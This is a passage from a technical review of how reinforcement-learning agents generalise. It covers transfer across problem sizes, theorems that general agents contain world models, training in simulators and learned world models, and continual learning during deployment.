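The failures had several causes. In Reward, the network's 30 layers limit how far information can travel, so the agent sometimes could not move towards a reward that was too far away. In Logistics, the network could not express whether a vehicle carrying a package was already in the right city. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics and Grid is also computationally intractable. A compact policy can solve these problems but not optimally, and the training rewarded optimal plans. Logistics results ranged from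 0% to 77% across the two algorithms and two ways of running the policy. In the 77% case, the plans were 77 times as long as the shortest ones, where those were known. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing fact to the state and rewarded reaching the goal without going in circles, the agent solved every Logistics test with plans about 11% longer than necessary.

The policy failed in Spanner for a reason closer to the previous view. The agent can get stuck, for instance by leaving behind a spanner it will need, and the network was capable of recognising such dead ends. A version that calculated the policy's values exactly on the small training problems solved all the tests, which suggests that ordinary training had sampled too few dead ends. In the other domains, the policies generalised to large problems after very thorough coverage of small ones. Training drew states evenly from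 all the reachable states in each small problem, and in Gripper performance got worse when the agent instead followed longer trajectories.

In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) asked when transfer across scales is possible in principle. Their agent assigns each history of observations and actions to one of a small number of abstract states, and chooses its action based only on that state. One example is the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent never sees its position, only whether its last step took it closer to the goal or farther away. Training runs begin within three steps of the goal, and test runs begin up to 50 steps away. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to find the goal in nearly the shortest time from any distance.

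Their theorem bounds the return lost in the test by the sum of two errors, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The first error measures how badly the abstract states misrepresent the rewards and transitions of the real task, and the second measures how much the abstract versions of the training and test tasks differ. Both errors count only in states that the best policy or the learned policy visits during the test. The theorem therefore guarantees transfer if the two tasks are nearly identical once the abstraction has removed their difference in size.

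The tolerance is small. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 10. A total discrepancy of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can reduce the return by up to 0.9, and at a discrepancy of about 0.11 the bound guarantees nothing.

In the hot-and-cold game, Mustakim and Lehnert varied how many recent steps the agent remembers. They computed the best action for every recent history that could occur in training, so poor learning could not affect the result. With one or two steps, the agent had too little information. Four steps worked well. Longer memories made performance worse again because the agent acted at random when it met histories that had never occurred in training. Training must still cover the abstract states such an agent uses, and adding detail to those states makes them harder to cover.

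Some tests are beyond any learning algorithm. Mustakim and Lehnert point out that an agent that has learned long division may have learned nothing of use for navigation, and unlimited data on division would not change that. In their less extreme example, a sign at the start of a corridor points towards the goal. An agent trained with signs pointing both ways can find the goal from any distance, but an agent trained only with signs pointing right fails when a sign points left.

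They also suggest that limiting agents to fewer abstract states may improve robust generalisation more than enlarging models does. The evidence is thin, consisting of a bound and two toy tasks whose abstractions they chose by hand.

### What a general agent has to know

A policy for stacking blocks needs only a few rules, but an agent that can pursue many goals needs much more information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover a world model from it, in the form of estimated transition probabilities.

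The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent must also be deterministic, so it always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

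Someone can estimate how often pressing a button opens a door by giving a competent agent a choice between two goals. The agent can step left and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or step right and succeed if the door opens more than k times. It picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the door opens 30% of the time, the agent steps right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. Its choice switches near k = 30, so they can infer the probability even if the agent's design includes no explicit model.

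For a transition with true probability p, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. For a rare event with p = 0.001, the limit is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. So an agent can be highly competent by this definition while knowing almost nothing about rare transitions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to contain a world model.

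They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives.

This theorem partly supports the view. The proof relies on a small set of simple goals, so success at a few tasks can imply enough knowledge to handle any task in the same environment, at least in principle. But an agent cannot become general without learning accurate information about how its environment works, and Richens and colleagues conclude that its ability to generalise is bounded by how well it can learn this. Where learning an accurate model is infeasible, they see no guarantee for long tasks and expect that some learning during use will be necessary. Shared structure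 makes learning the model easier if a few observations can settle many transitions at once, as a measurement of gravity does for every falling object. Without that structure, the agent needs evidence about each transition separately, so the coverage problem remains.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true state, because an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

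Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent at goals of every depth. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and considers only the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse. They replace the general guarantee with one for single transitions, whose error is at most

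1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.037, about half the figure from the original theorem. A developer could then rely on plans that use only certified transitions. But the certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can only confirm an agent's knowledge of probabilities that somebody already knows.

### Conditions for relying on structure

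Some environments have no useful structure. If a lock has a ten-digit code, someone who has made a billion wrong guesses still has no idea which of the remaining codes is right. Most real problems surely have more structure than that, but a developer cannot easily check how much. Calculating coverability requires knowing the probability of reaching every state under every policy, and a developer who knew those probabilities would have little left to learn about the environment.

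Even when a problem has shared structure, the learner still has to find it. The regret bound of Xie and colleagues assumes Bellman completeness, as do most of the favourable offline theorems. For environments with a large part the agent cannot influence, they call their result a "luckiness" guarantee, because it is unclear how to construct a set of candidates that satisfies completeness in every such problem. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) still assumes both completeness and coverability, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists robustness to violations of such assumptions as an open problem.

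The experiments on transfer don't show that agents can find shared structure on their own, because people supplied the objects and relations for the planning problems and the abstractions for the grid and the corridor. Go is better evidence that networks can do this, but self-play used an exact simulator and could generate as many games as the developers' computing power allowed.

The structure also has to stay the same. The regret bound compares runs within one environment, the larger planning problems obey the same rules as the small ones, and the world-model theorem requires fixed transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. To adapt, the agent has to know which variables cause which others, and it cannot always infer this from transition probabilities.

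When the rules change, shared structure can make an agent fail in many situations at once. If somebody reversed the signs in the corridor, the agent would walk the wrong way from every starting point, because it would still follow the signs that used to lead it to the goal from all of them.

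## The view that simulators can supply the missing situations

People who hold this view want to use simulators to generate experience for robots, cars and other agents whose environments have no explicit rules, much as self-play generates experience for Go programs.

The fund with ten recorded crisis days shows how a simulator could help. The fund's new policy would spend 5% of its days in a crisis, 50 times the share in the recorded data. A simulator could make half of its days crisis days. The ratio of the policy's share to the simulator's share would then be 0.1 for crisis days and only 1.9 for ordinary days. A simulated bankruptcy also costs the fund nothing. These benefits assume that the simulated crises resemble real ones.

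### Randomising a simulator's settings

A physics simulator has settings such as friction, mass and lighting, and its builders rarely know the true values. With domain randomisation, developers instead choose a range for each setting, and the program draws new values from these ranges at the start of every run. One policy trains on all the variants, so it cannot depend on any single value. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should be one more variant.

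Developers decide which simulator settings to vary and by how much. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe transfer from simulators as a key part of applying reinforcement learning to robots, but domain randomisation was not enough in their own test. A robot arm had to push a 75 mm-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. The simulator varied the table's friction and added noise to the agent's observations. The trained policy failed on the real arm, and further training on that arm did not fix this in any of six runs.

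One task is weak evidence about the method in general, but it does illustrate that randomisation helps only if some combination of settings comes close to reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume in their analysis that no combination does, for instance because the simulator leaves out part of what happens when objects touch.

### Generating levels from random seeds

Domain randomisation changes the numbers in a scene, while procedural generation builds new scenes. The developer writes a program that uses a stream of random numbers to set the whole layout, such as where to put a wall or a river. A starting number, called the seed, fixes the whole stream, so the same seed always gives the same level. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion levels. The developer's rules limit what those levels can contain, so if the program has no rule for bridges, no seed will produce one.

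The video game Minecraft generates a new world for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a map. Collecting a diamond there takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the first agent to do it from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps. A learned world model also contributed to the result by providing much of the agents' practice. Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, allows a more direct test of how well skill carries over to new levels.

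### Choosing environments by regret

Random generation becomes wasteful as the space of possible environments grows. If an instructive level needs eight features, and the generator includes each one time in ten, that level turns up once in 100 million. Jiang (2023) makes this argument in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* to support unsupervised environment design, in which a second process, the teacher, looks for environments where the agent has the most to gain.

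The teacher measures potential gain by regret. Xie and colleagues used this word for a shortfall summed over many runs, but here it means the shortfall in a single environment. Let θ stand for the settings of an environment and V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in it. Then

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The teacher picks the θ that makes regret as large as possible, and the agent adjusts π to make it small. If neither can improve any further, the agent has the policy that solves

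min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ).

Suppose the best possible policy scores 1 in an easy maze and the agent scores 0.95. In a hard maze they score 0.9 and 0.2, and in a maze with no exit both score 0. Regret, the difference between the two scores, is 0.05, 0.7 and 0, so the teacher picks the hard maze. A teacher that picked the maze where the agent scores lowest would choose the one with no exit, where there is nothing to learn.

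Nobody knows the best policy's score in a new environment, so the teacher has to estimate regret. A method called PAIRED trains two agents and uses the difference between their scores. In a car-racing game, Jiang reports, this often led to simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. Jiang's own methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret, and one of them works by repeated editing:

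1. A generator produces random levels, and the program stores those with high estimated regret.
2. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
3. The program makes small changes to these levels and estimates regret again.
4. It adds the edited levels with high regret to the store.

The levels start simple and get harder as the agent improves. An earlier version of the method, without editing, narrowed the gap between training and test scores on 7 of the 16 Procgen games. People still define the space of environments from which the teacher chooses, and the guarantee about worst-case regret covers only that space.

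In more recent work, a language model takes the teacher's place. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games through a keyboard and mouse. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, proposes tasks the agent can probably manage, focuses on its weaker skills, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers tested this in ASKA, a game the agent had never trained on. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent at first reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter, but after several rounds of practice it passed them all. Since Gemini's scores also drove the training, some of that gain could come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly rather than getting better at the tasks. A second test avoids this problem. After practising on tasks Gemini proposed, the agent followed human instructions far enough into the game to build a shelter within an hour, which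 the original agent could not do.

### Training inside a learned world model

A learned world model replaces the hand-written simulator with a neural network that predicts what follows from an action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one to train an agent called Dreamer 4:

1. The network learns from recorded Minecraft videos to predict the next frame. Only a small share of the videos has to come with the player's keystrokes and mouse movements.
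2. The network then learns to predict, for a given task, what the recorded players did and what reward followed.
3. Each training trajectory starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the network predicts the next frame and the reward, and the cycle repeats.
4. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if their predicted return is better than expected, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

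Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI. Training in simulation covers more situations than the recordings do because the policy can try actions that no recorded player took at that moment. The recordings and the policy's own choices together determine which situations are covered.

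Newer world models generate whole scenes from a written description. In *SIMA 2*, an agent practised in urban scenes from one of these models, Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised. Genie 3 also generated those landscapes, so the experiment shows transfer between generated worlds but not whether the skill would carry over to a real one.

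Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. A search for diamonds would take longer than that. Its developer, Google DeepMind, lists other limits in *Genie 4*: details drift as a simulation runs, the model does not reproduce real places exactly, and interactions between several agents are hard to model.

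Results on physical robots are stronger evidence, because the test takes place outside the model. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot policy first imitated demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. Its average success rate over four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real trials with generated ones. It averaged 82% over five tasks, against 56% for HIL-SERL, a method that learns from real trials and human corrections. Both methods had the same demonstrations and rules for human help.

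### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result from around 2000, bounds the difference between a policy's value in a simulator and its value in reality. It depends on ε, the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states in any state and for any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, the difference is at most

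γε/(1 − γ)².

With an error of 1% per step and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. The largest possible value is 100, so a simulator that is 99% accurate at every step comes with almost no guarantee.

The classic bound is too pessimistic for long tasks. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, it lets another 1% of the probability go wrong at every step, until more than all of it has gone wrong. In fact at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability is still right after t steps. Using this, they prove that the difference is at most

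1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is 49.7 in the same example. No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a fund earns a reward of 1 every day in the simulator, but in reality also faces a 1% chance each day of going bankrupt and earning nothing from then on. The policy is worth 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

These figures apply to a policy fixed in advance. An agent that picks the best policy in the simulator can lose twice as much relative to the truly best policy, because the simulator may undervalue that policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. Even Lobel and Parr's bound then guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 99.5 out of 100. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, where the loss is at most 2H²ε. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 over 100 steps requires an error of at most one part in 2,000.

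Because ε is the largest error in any state and for any action, one badly modelled situation is enough to spoil the guarantee. A model learned from data tends to have its largest errors where the data are thin, so training inside it doesn't escape the coverage problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) names both model accuracy and data coverage as limits on generated trajectories.

### Exploiting a simulator's errors

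The main objection to this view is that a simulator contains only what its makers or its training data put there. An agent can't learn about a kind of crisis that the simulator never produces. It can also learn false things, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the highest simulated return, even when that return exists only because of an error in the simulator. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that policies may adapt to a model's flaws in this way.

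More simulated experience does not help much with a simulator's consistent mistakes about what follows from an action. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random noise averaging zero in the predicted rewards does not bias the direction in which a standard algorithm adjusts the policy, and that the noise's effect shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. A consistent mistake about an action's consequences does not tend to average out in this way, and the agent will find it more reliably the longer it trains.

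*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the objection by defining a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. Suppose the agent can choose from a set that includes a policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The paper proves that a model that does not rank the policies in this set exactly as the real environment does must reverse the order of some pair, unless the model or the environment values them all equally. Limiting the agent to policies close to the best one does not remove the problem.

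This is less alarming than the title suggests. The theorem says that a reversal exists, but the difference in value may be tiny and training may never come across it. A second theorem deals with size. Let t be the largest reversal a developer will tolerate, so that the model and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than t each. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is guaranteed as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

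[ 1 + t + √( (1 − t)² + 4t/ε ) ] / 2.

For a model error of 1% and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 11 steps. At a horizon of 100 steps, the same model could rank two policies in the wrong order even if their returns differ by nearly 50 in both the simulator and the real environment.

The harm this does in practice varies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences over 30 test episodes. It attributes this to the agent looking only a few steps ahead and making a new plan at every step. Robots that handle objects have more trouble. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) finds that video models are too optimistic about failures that depend on contact, so a grasp that slips in reality may succeed in the model.

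*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, WorldSync and CtrlWorld, by using each to improve the same starting policies, with equal amounts of real and generated experience. WorldSync, which follows the robot's commands more closely, improved the policy on all four real tasks. With CtrlWorld, the policy stayed the same or got worse on two of them. Final success rates differed by 12 to 24 percentage points. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the smallest gap is only three trials, but WorldSync's rate was higher on every task.

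Developers keep generated trajectories short and start them from real states so that errors have little time to accumulate. They can also discard generated experience that the model's data do not support. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict filter discards useful experience while a loose one admits states the model cannot predict, and calls the right setting an open question. Both methods keep the agent close to its data, so they lose some of the coverage the simulator was meant to add.

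### Broad video and learning to explore

One reply to the objection is that a model's training data can be far broader than the experience of the agent that uses it. Online video contains floods, collisions and falling objects that a single robot or fleet of cars may never have met. A similar argument supports using generated scenes in Waymo's simulator for driverless cars. Dreamer 4 offers some support, since its world model got most of its knowledge from videos without recorded actions. *GeniWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained on a few demonstrations in one setting could predict what a robot would see in unfamiliar ones, and that trajectories generated with the model made robot policies more robust.

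A model with broad knowledge may still be inaccurate for a particular machine. *WorldSample* started from a model pretrained on general video, which predicted the target robot poorly until the researchers adapted it with data from that robot. Video is also of little use for a market simulator, which has to predict how other traders will respond.

The other reply is to accept that the simulator is wrong and use it for something that needs less accuracy. Wagenmaker and colleagues use it to learn how to explore, which they argue is often easier than learning to do the task. Pushing a puck to an exact place takes precise movements, but almost any policy that touches the puck produces useful data about how it slides.

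Their simplest example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the agent chooses between two actions, and the simulator matches reality until the last step. Only an agent that has picked the first action every time reaches the state where the two differ. This state leads to the best reward in reality but is not worth visiting in the simulator, so the trained policy always picks the second action. An agent that adds random actions to this policy needs a number of attempts that grows like 2ᴴ to find the state, or about a million for 20 steps. A set of policies trained in the simulator to reach as many different states as possible will go there directly.

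They prove that with this kind of exploration, plus some random actions, the number of real runs needed grows only as a power of H. However, the power is 16, and for a 20-step lock the proof requires a simulator accurate to about one part in 160,000. The robot arm experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained 15 exploration policies in the simulator for 20 million steps, rewarding them for progress on the task and for behaving differently from one another. These policies then collected data on the real arm, and a new policy learned from the data. It solved the task in all six runs, whereas the policy trained to do the task in the simulator had failed in all six.

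This use of simulators gives up part of the original claim, because the agent still has to learn from live trials, and it doesn't help where such trials are too dangerous. Where live trials are possible, they can also correct the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, and describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that feeds the new policy's trajectories back into the world model. *WorldSample* does the same with trials on the real robot. These trials included failures and recoveries that the demonstrations lacked, and the researchers think this variety is why the updated model made good predictions in situations outside the demonstrations.

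## The view that agents must keep learning after deployment

A robot that sends its latest trials back to a world model is already learning during use. Some researchers believe that every capable agent will always have to do this, however good its training was. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) aims to build long-lived agents that keep learning in a world "vastly more complex" than they are. On this view, an agent is too small to store everything it would need to know about its world, so it should keep relearning what matters at the moment. This argument would apply even if data were plentiful and the world's rules never changed.

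### A world too big to store

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out this idea in 2024 as the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) quotes their statement that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the value or the best action for every state, so it has to make sound decisions from a limited understanding. Javed had already presented the hypothesis in a 2023 talk. According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he argued that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

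In the ten-asset market, an agent with perfect data on every state would still lack the memory to store the best action for each one. If the last two minutes of price moves matter, there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ states. Each action is one of 59,049 possible sets of holdings and takes two bytes to record, so the full table would fill about 11 million terabytes. The agent would need a compact rule instead, and the hypothesis is that for many problems no rule small enough to store is as good as the full table.

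Javed and Sutton do not expect faster computers to solve this, because the world becomes more complex along with the agent. Jeen gives two reasons why this might happen. More computing power allows finer sensors, whose data are harder to simulate. It also fills the world with more capable agents, which any full model has to include. A simulation of a Go game against a beginner can treat the opponent's moves as nearly random, but a simulation of a game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, has to contain AlphaZero's policy.

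The argument about other agents is convincing where those agents are the main thing to predict, as in a game or a market. It is weaker for a heating system, since a building's physics does not get harder to predict when computers get faster. Finer sensors matter only if the extra detail affects what the agent should do.

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a large enough simulator might eventually be accurate enough to train agents for the real world. But models could also become alike by leaving out the same details. Jeen leaves the question open but expects the world to stay big in the short run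 and probably get smaller in the long run.

### Tracking and converging

A learning algorithm converges if it settles on one policy or prediction, and it tracks if it keeps adjusting to recent experience. Tracking is an obvious choice when the world changes. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even when the world's rules never change.

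*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) gives a small example in which a program wanders at random among 20 places, ten black ones side by side and ten white ones. The program occasionally observes the colour of the place it is in, and before each observation it must give a probability that the colour will be black. It is not told which place it is in and can store only one number, w, from which it computes this probability as y = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour it then observes.

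Half of all looks show black in the long run, so the best fixed prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.69 per look. A tracking program instead changes w after each look:

w ← w + α(s − y)

Here s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size α sets how much the latest look changes w. Suppose α is 4 and w starts at 0. A black look raises w to 2 and the prediction to 88%, so a second black look adds a loss of only 0.13 and raises the prediction to 92%. If the program then crosses into the white region, its next look adds a loss of 2.56. The prediction then falls to 23%, so another white look adds only 0.26. The program's loss is high at each border but lower than the fixed prediction's at most looks in between.

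With the best step size, the tracker's average loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80% of its steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them, and 0.45 when it looked on 20%. Tracking therefore helps most when the agent gets many observations before its situation changes. Very large step sizes made the tracker worse than the fixed prediction, because they pushed its prediction so far toward one colour that reversing it took many looks.

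The tracker's advantage comes from the limit on what the program can observe and store. A program given its position could use a fixed table and never be wrong. Even without its position, a program with a fixed rule could do well by storing the last colour it observed and predicting it again. The number w is itself a small memory of recent observations, so the example shows that an agent needs to keep updating something, but not necessarily the weights of its policy.

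Koop also tested tracking in Go on a 5 × 5 board, comparing a converging program with a tracking program. Both judged a position by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself, so each weight reflected a pattern's average value. The tracking program learned new weights before every move, using 10,000 simulated games that began at the current position. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, but in one of Koop's positions only a particular move near the corner saves Black's stones. The tracking program can learn this during the game.

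The tracking program won 62.5% of games when the patterns covered a single point, and 86.5% when they covered up to 3 × 3 points. It also used less than half the computing time. Its advantage grew with more detailed patterns, but it should have shrunk if limited memory were the whole explanation. Koop found the increase slightly surprising and suggested that when play is close to perfect, a small edge is enough to win.

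Combining long-term and short-term weights worked better still. In tests that David Silver ran on a larger board, a program with only long-term weights won 5% of games against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source Go program. One with only short-term weights won 18%, and one with both won 32%. However, the programs that adapted during play had an exact simulator and learned from 1,000 to 10,000 simulated games before each move. The results are good evidence that adapting to the current situation helps, but not that an agent can do so from real experience alone.

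### An agent inside its own environment

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) states the hypothesis mathematically. The paper's agent observes an endless stream of data and predicts what comes next. Its capacity is the most information its memory can hold about the past, and its error is the average gap between its predictions and those of a predictor that remembers everything.

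They prove that this error is the sum of two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is information about the future that the agent had in memory and has since discarded. Implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to store. Losing a fact about the past does no harm if the fact no longer helps to predict the future, so a good agent with limited memory should forget a lot.

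Kumar and colleagues want test environments in which the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning. They do not prove that the real world is like this. They concede that in some environments an agent with limited capacity can do as well as possible with a fixed policy, but they consider such environments unrealistic. This can happen, for instance, when old and new observations are equally informative, so the agent gains nothing by replacing one with the other.

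A fixed limit on memory is somewhat arbitrary, since a developer could always build a larger agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, avoid this problem by making the agent part of its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can carry out any computation, so a finite region of the grid can run an agent. The agent is then an automaton whose fixed rules turn an input and its current internal state into an output and a new internal state. The agent can be any finite size, and the grid will still be larger because it is infinite.

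They then propose a measure called interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that produces x when given y. An agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both what the agent receives and what it does. An agent that always repeats one action scores close to zero, because a short program describes its future with or without the past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from what came before. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score grows roughly in proportion to the agent's capacity, so a larger agent can always do better.

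Nobody can compute K in general, so they replace it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is the squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy. They prove that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to learn, and the advantage of further learning disappears.

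The result follows almost directly from how Lewandowski and colleagues define the score. It does not prove that a frozen trading agent earns less or that a frozen driverless car has more accidents. To connect the score to ordinary goals, they separately claim that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can also learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but they label this as speculation. The original definition also gives a high score to a machine that repeatedly steps through a long, complicated list of actions, which few people would call learning.

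Their experiment has no outside world, so the agent sees only its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next one. It has to find actions that the frozen predictor gets wrong and the learning predictor gets right. A policy network made only of linear layers kept finding such actions by producing a wave whose pattern kept changing, and it scored higher with more capacity, especially with more layers. A network with the usual nonlinear units collapsed into actions with no predictable structure.

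The linear network's success has limited practical use, because a stack of linear layers can compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The networks also had at most four layers. The training method has to calculate through ten future steps at once, which may have destabilised the nonlinear networks. Lewandowski and colleagues say this could explain part of the difference between the linear and nonlinear networks.

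### Adapting without changing the weights

In this formal framework, an automaton stops learning only when its internal state stops changing. An agent with fixed weights and a changing memory therefore still counts as learning.

Jeen tested such agents on three simulated walking robots. The training data came from robots with half or one and a half times their normal mass and damping, and the tests used normal and doubled values. The agent wasn't told which values applied, but it could work out how the robot was responding from a memory network's summary of the last 32 steps. This agent roughly matched or beat every alternative in all six tests, with the clearest gains at doubled values. How an agent used its history mattered, since feeding the last four observations and actions directly into the policy was worse than having no memory in five of the six tests.

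Language models adapt in a similar way through in-context learning. The weights stay the same during a conversation, but each output depends on the text so far, so an example, a correction or the result of a failed attempt can change what the model does next. The change takes effect immediately and may need only one observation, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves notes. The context also has a maximum length, so on long tasks the system must choose what to keep, and it can make both kinds of error that Kumar and colleagues describe.

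An agent has to acquire this ability in training, so incomplete coverage can limit it too. In the hot-and-cold game of Mustakim and Lehnert, agents with longer memories did worse because they met histories that had never occurred in training. A language model has learned from far more varied histories than those agents, but its context can still contain a kind of evidence it never learned to use.

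### Learning from one life

A deployed agent gathers experience slowly and cannot rerun events. After ten days of its first crisis, the fund would have only a rough estimate of the average daily return in a crisis, and by then the crisis may be over. Running many copies of an agent helps when they meet different situations, as cars in different cities do, but a thousand copies of a trading agent would all face the same market.

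Supporters can reply that a tracking agent needs to learn only about its present situation, which may take little data. Jeen's work on heating and cooling gives this reply some support. An agent called PEARL started with no data about a building. For three hours it chose the actions whose results it could least predict. It then planned with a learned model, which it updated at the end of each day. Jeen ran it for a year in three simulated buildings. The table compares its emissions with those of an ordinary rule-based controller and of an agent that had first practised for ten simulated years in the same building.

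| Building | Rule-based controller | PEARL | Agent with ten years' practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use building, Athens | 68.09 t CO₂ | 46.67 t | 45.49 t |
| Office block, Athens | 9.61 t | 10.45 t | 8.08 t |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.74 t | 20.02 t | 19.75 t |

PEARL performed nearly as well as the practised agent in two buildings, but beat the simple controller in only one. It kept the average temperature within the target range on at least 98% of days. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that also started from scratch, missed it on 32% to 51% of days. Jeen does not expect three hours of data to be enough for more complicated systems.

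Continued learning may also bring no benefit. When Jeen let agents that had trained on a fixed dataset learn from another 250,000 steps of live experience, none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance.

An agent can correct some mistakes, such as letting a building get too warm, but others are permanent. If an agent must fail ten times to learn to avoid a failure, and each attempt has a 10% chance of destroying it, it has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. The theory of tracking mostly does not account for this risk. In the framework of Kumar and colleagues, the agent only makes predictions, which cannot end the stream of data. Error is averaged over an endless run, so any finite period of bad predictions does not affect it.

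An agent that stops learning at deployment can still make a fatal mistake, and its copies will repeat it. Developers can let an agent practise dangerous situations in a simulator and restrict live learning to places where errors do little harm. Both precautions require developers to know beforehand which mistakes are permanent, and in an unfamiliar situation they may not.

### Losing the ability to learn

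Even an agent with plenty of safe experience may gradually lose the ability to learn from it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes this loss of plasticity, which prevents a network from acquiring new knowledge, from catastrophic forgetting, which erases old knowledge. The paper attributes loss of plasticity to learning early tasks, which can push the network's weights into a region that ordinary training then fails to leave.

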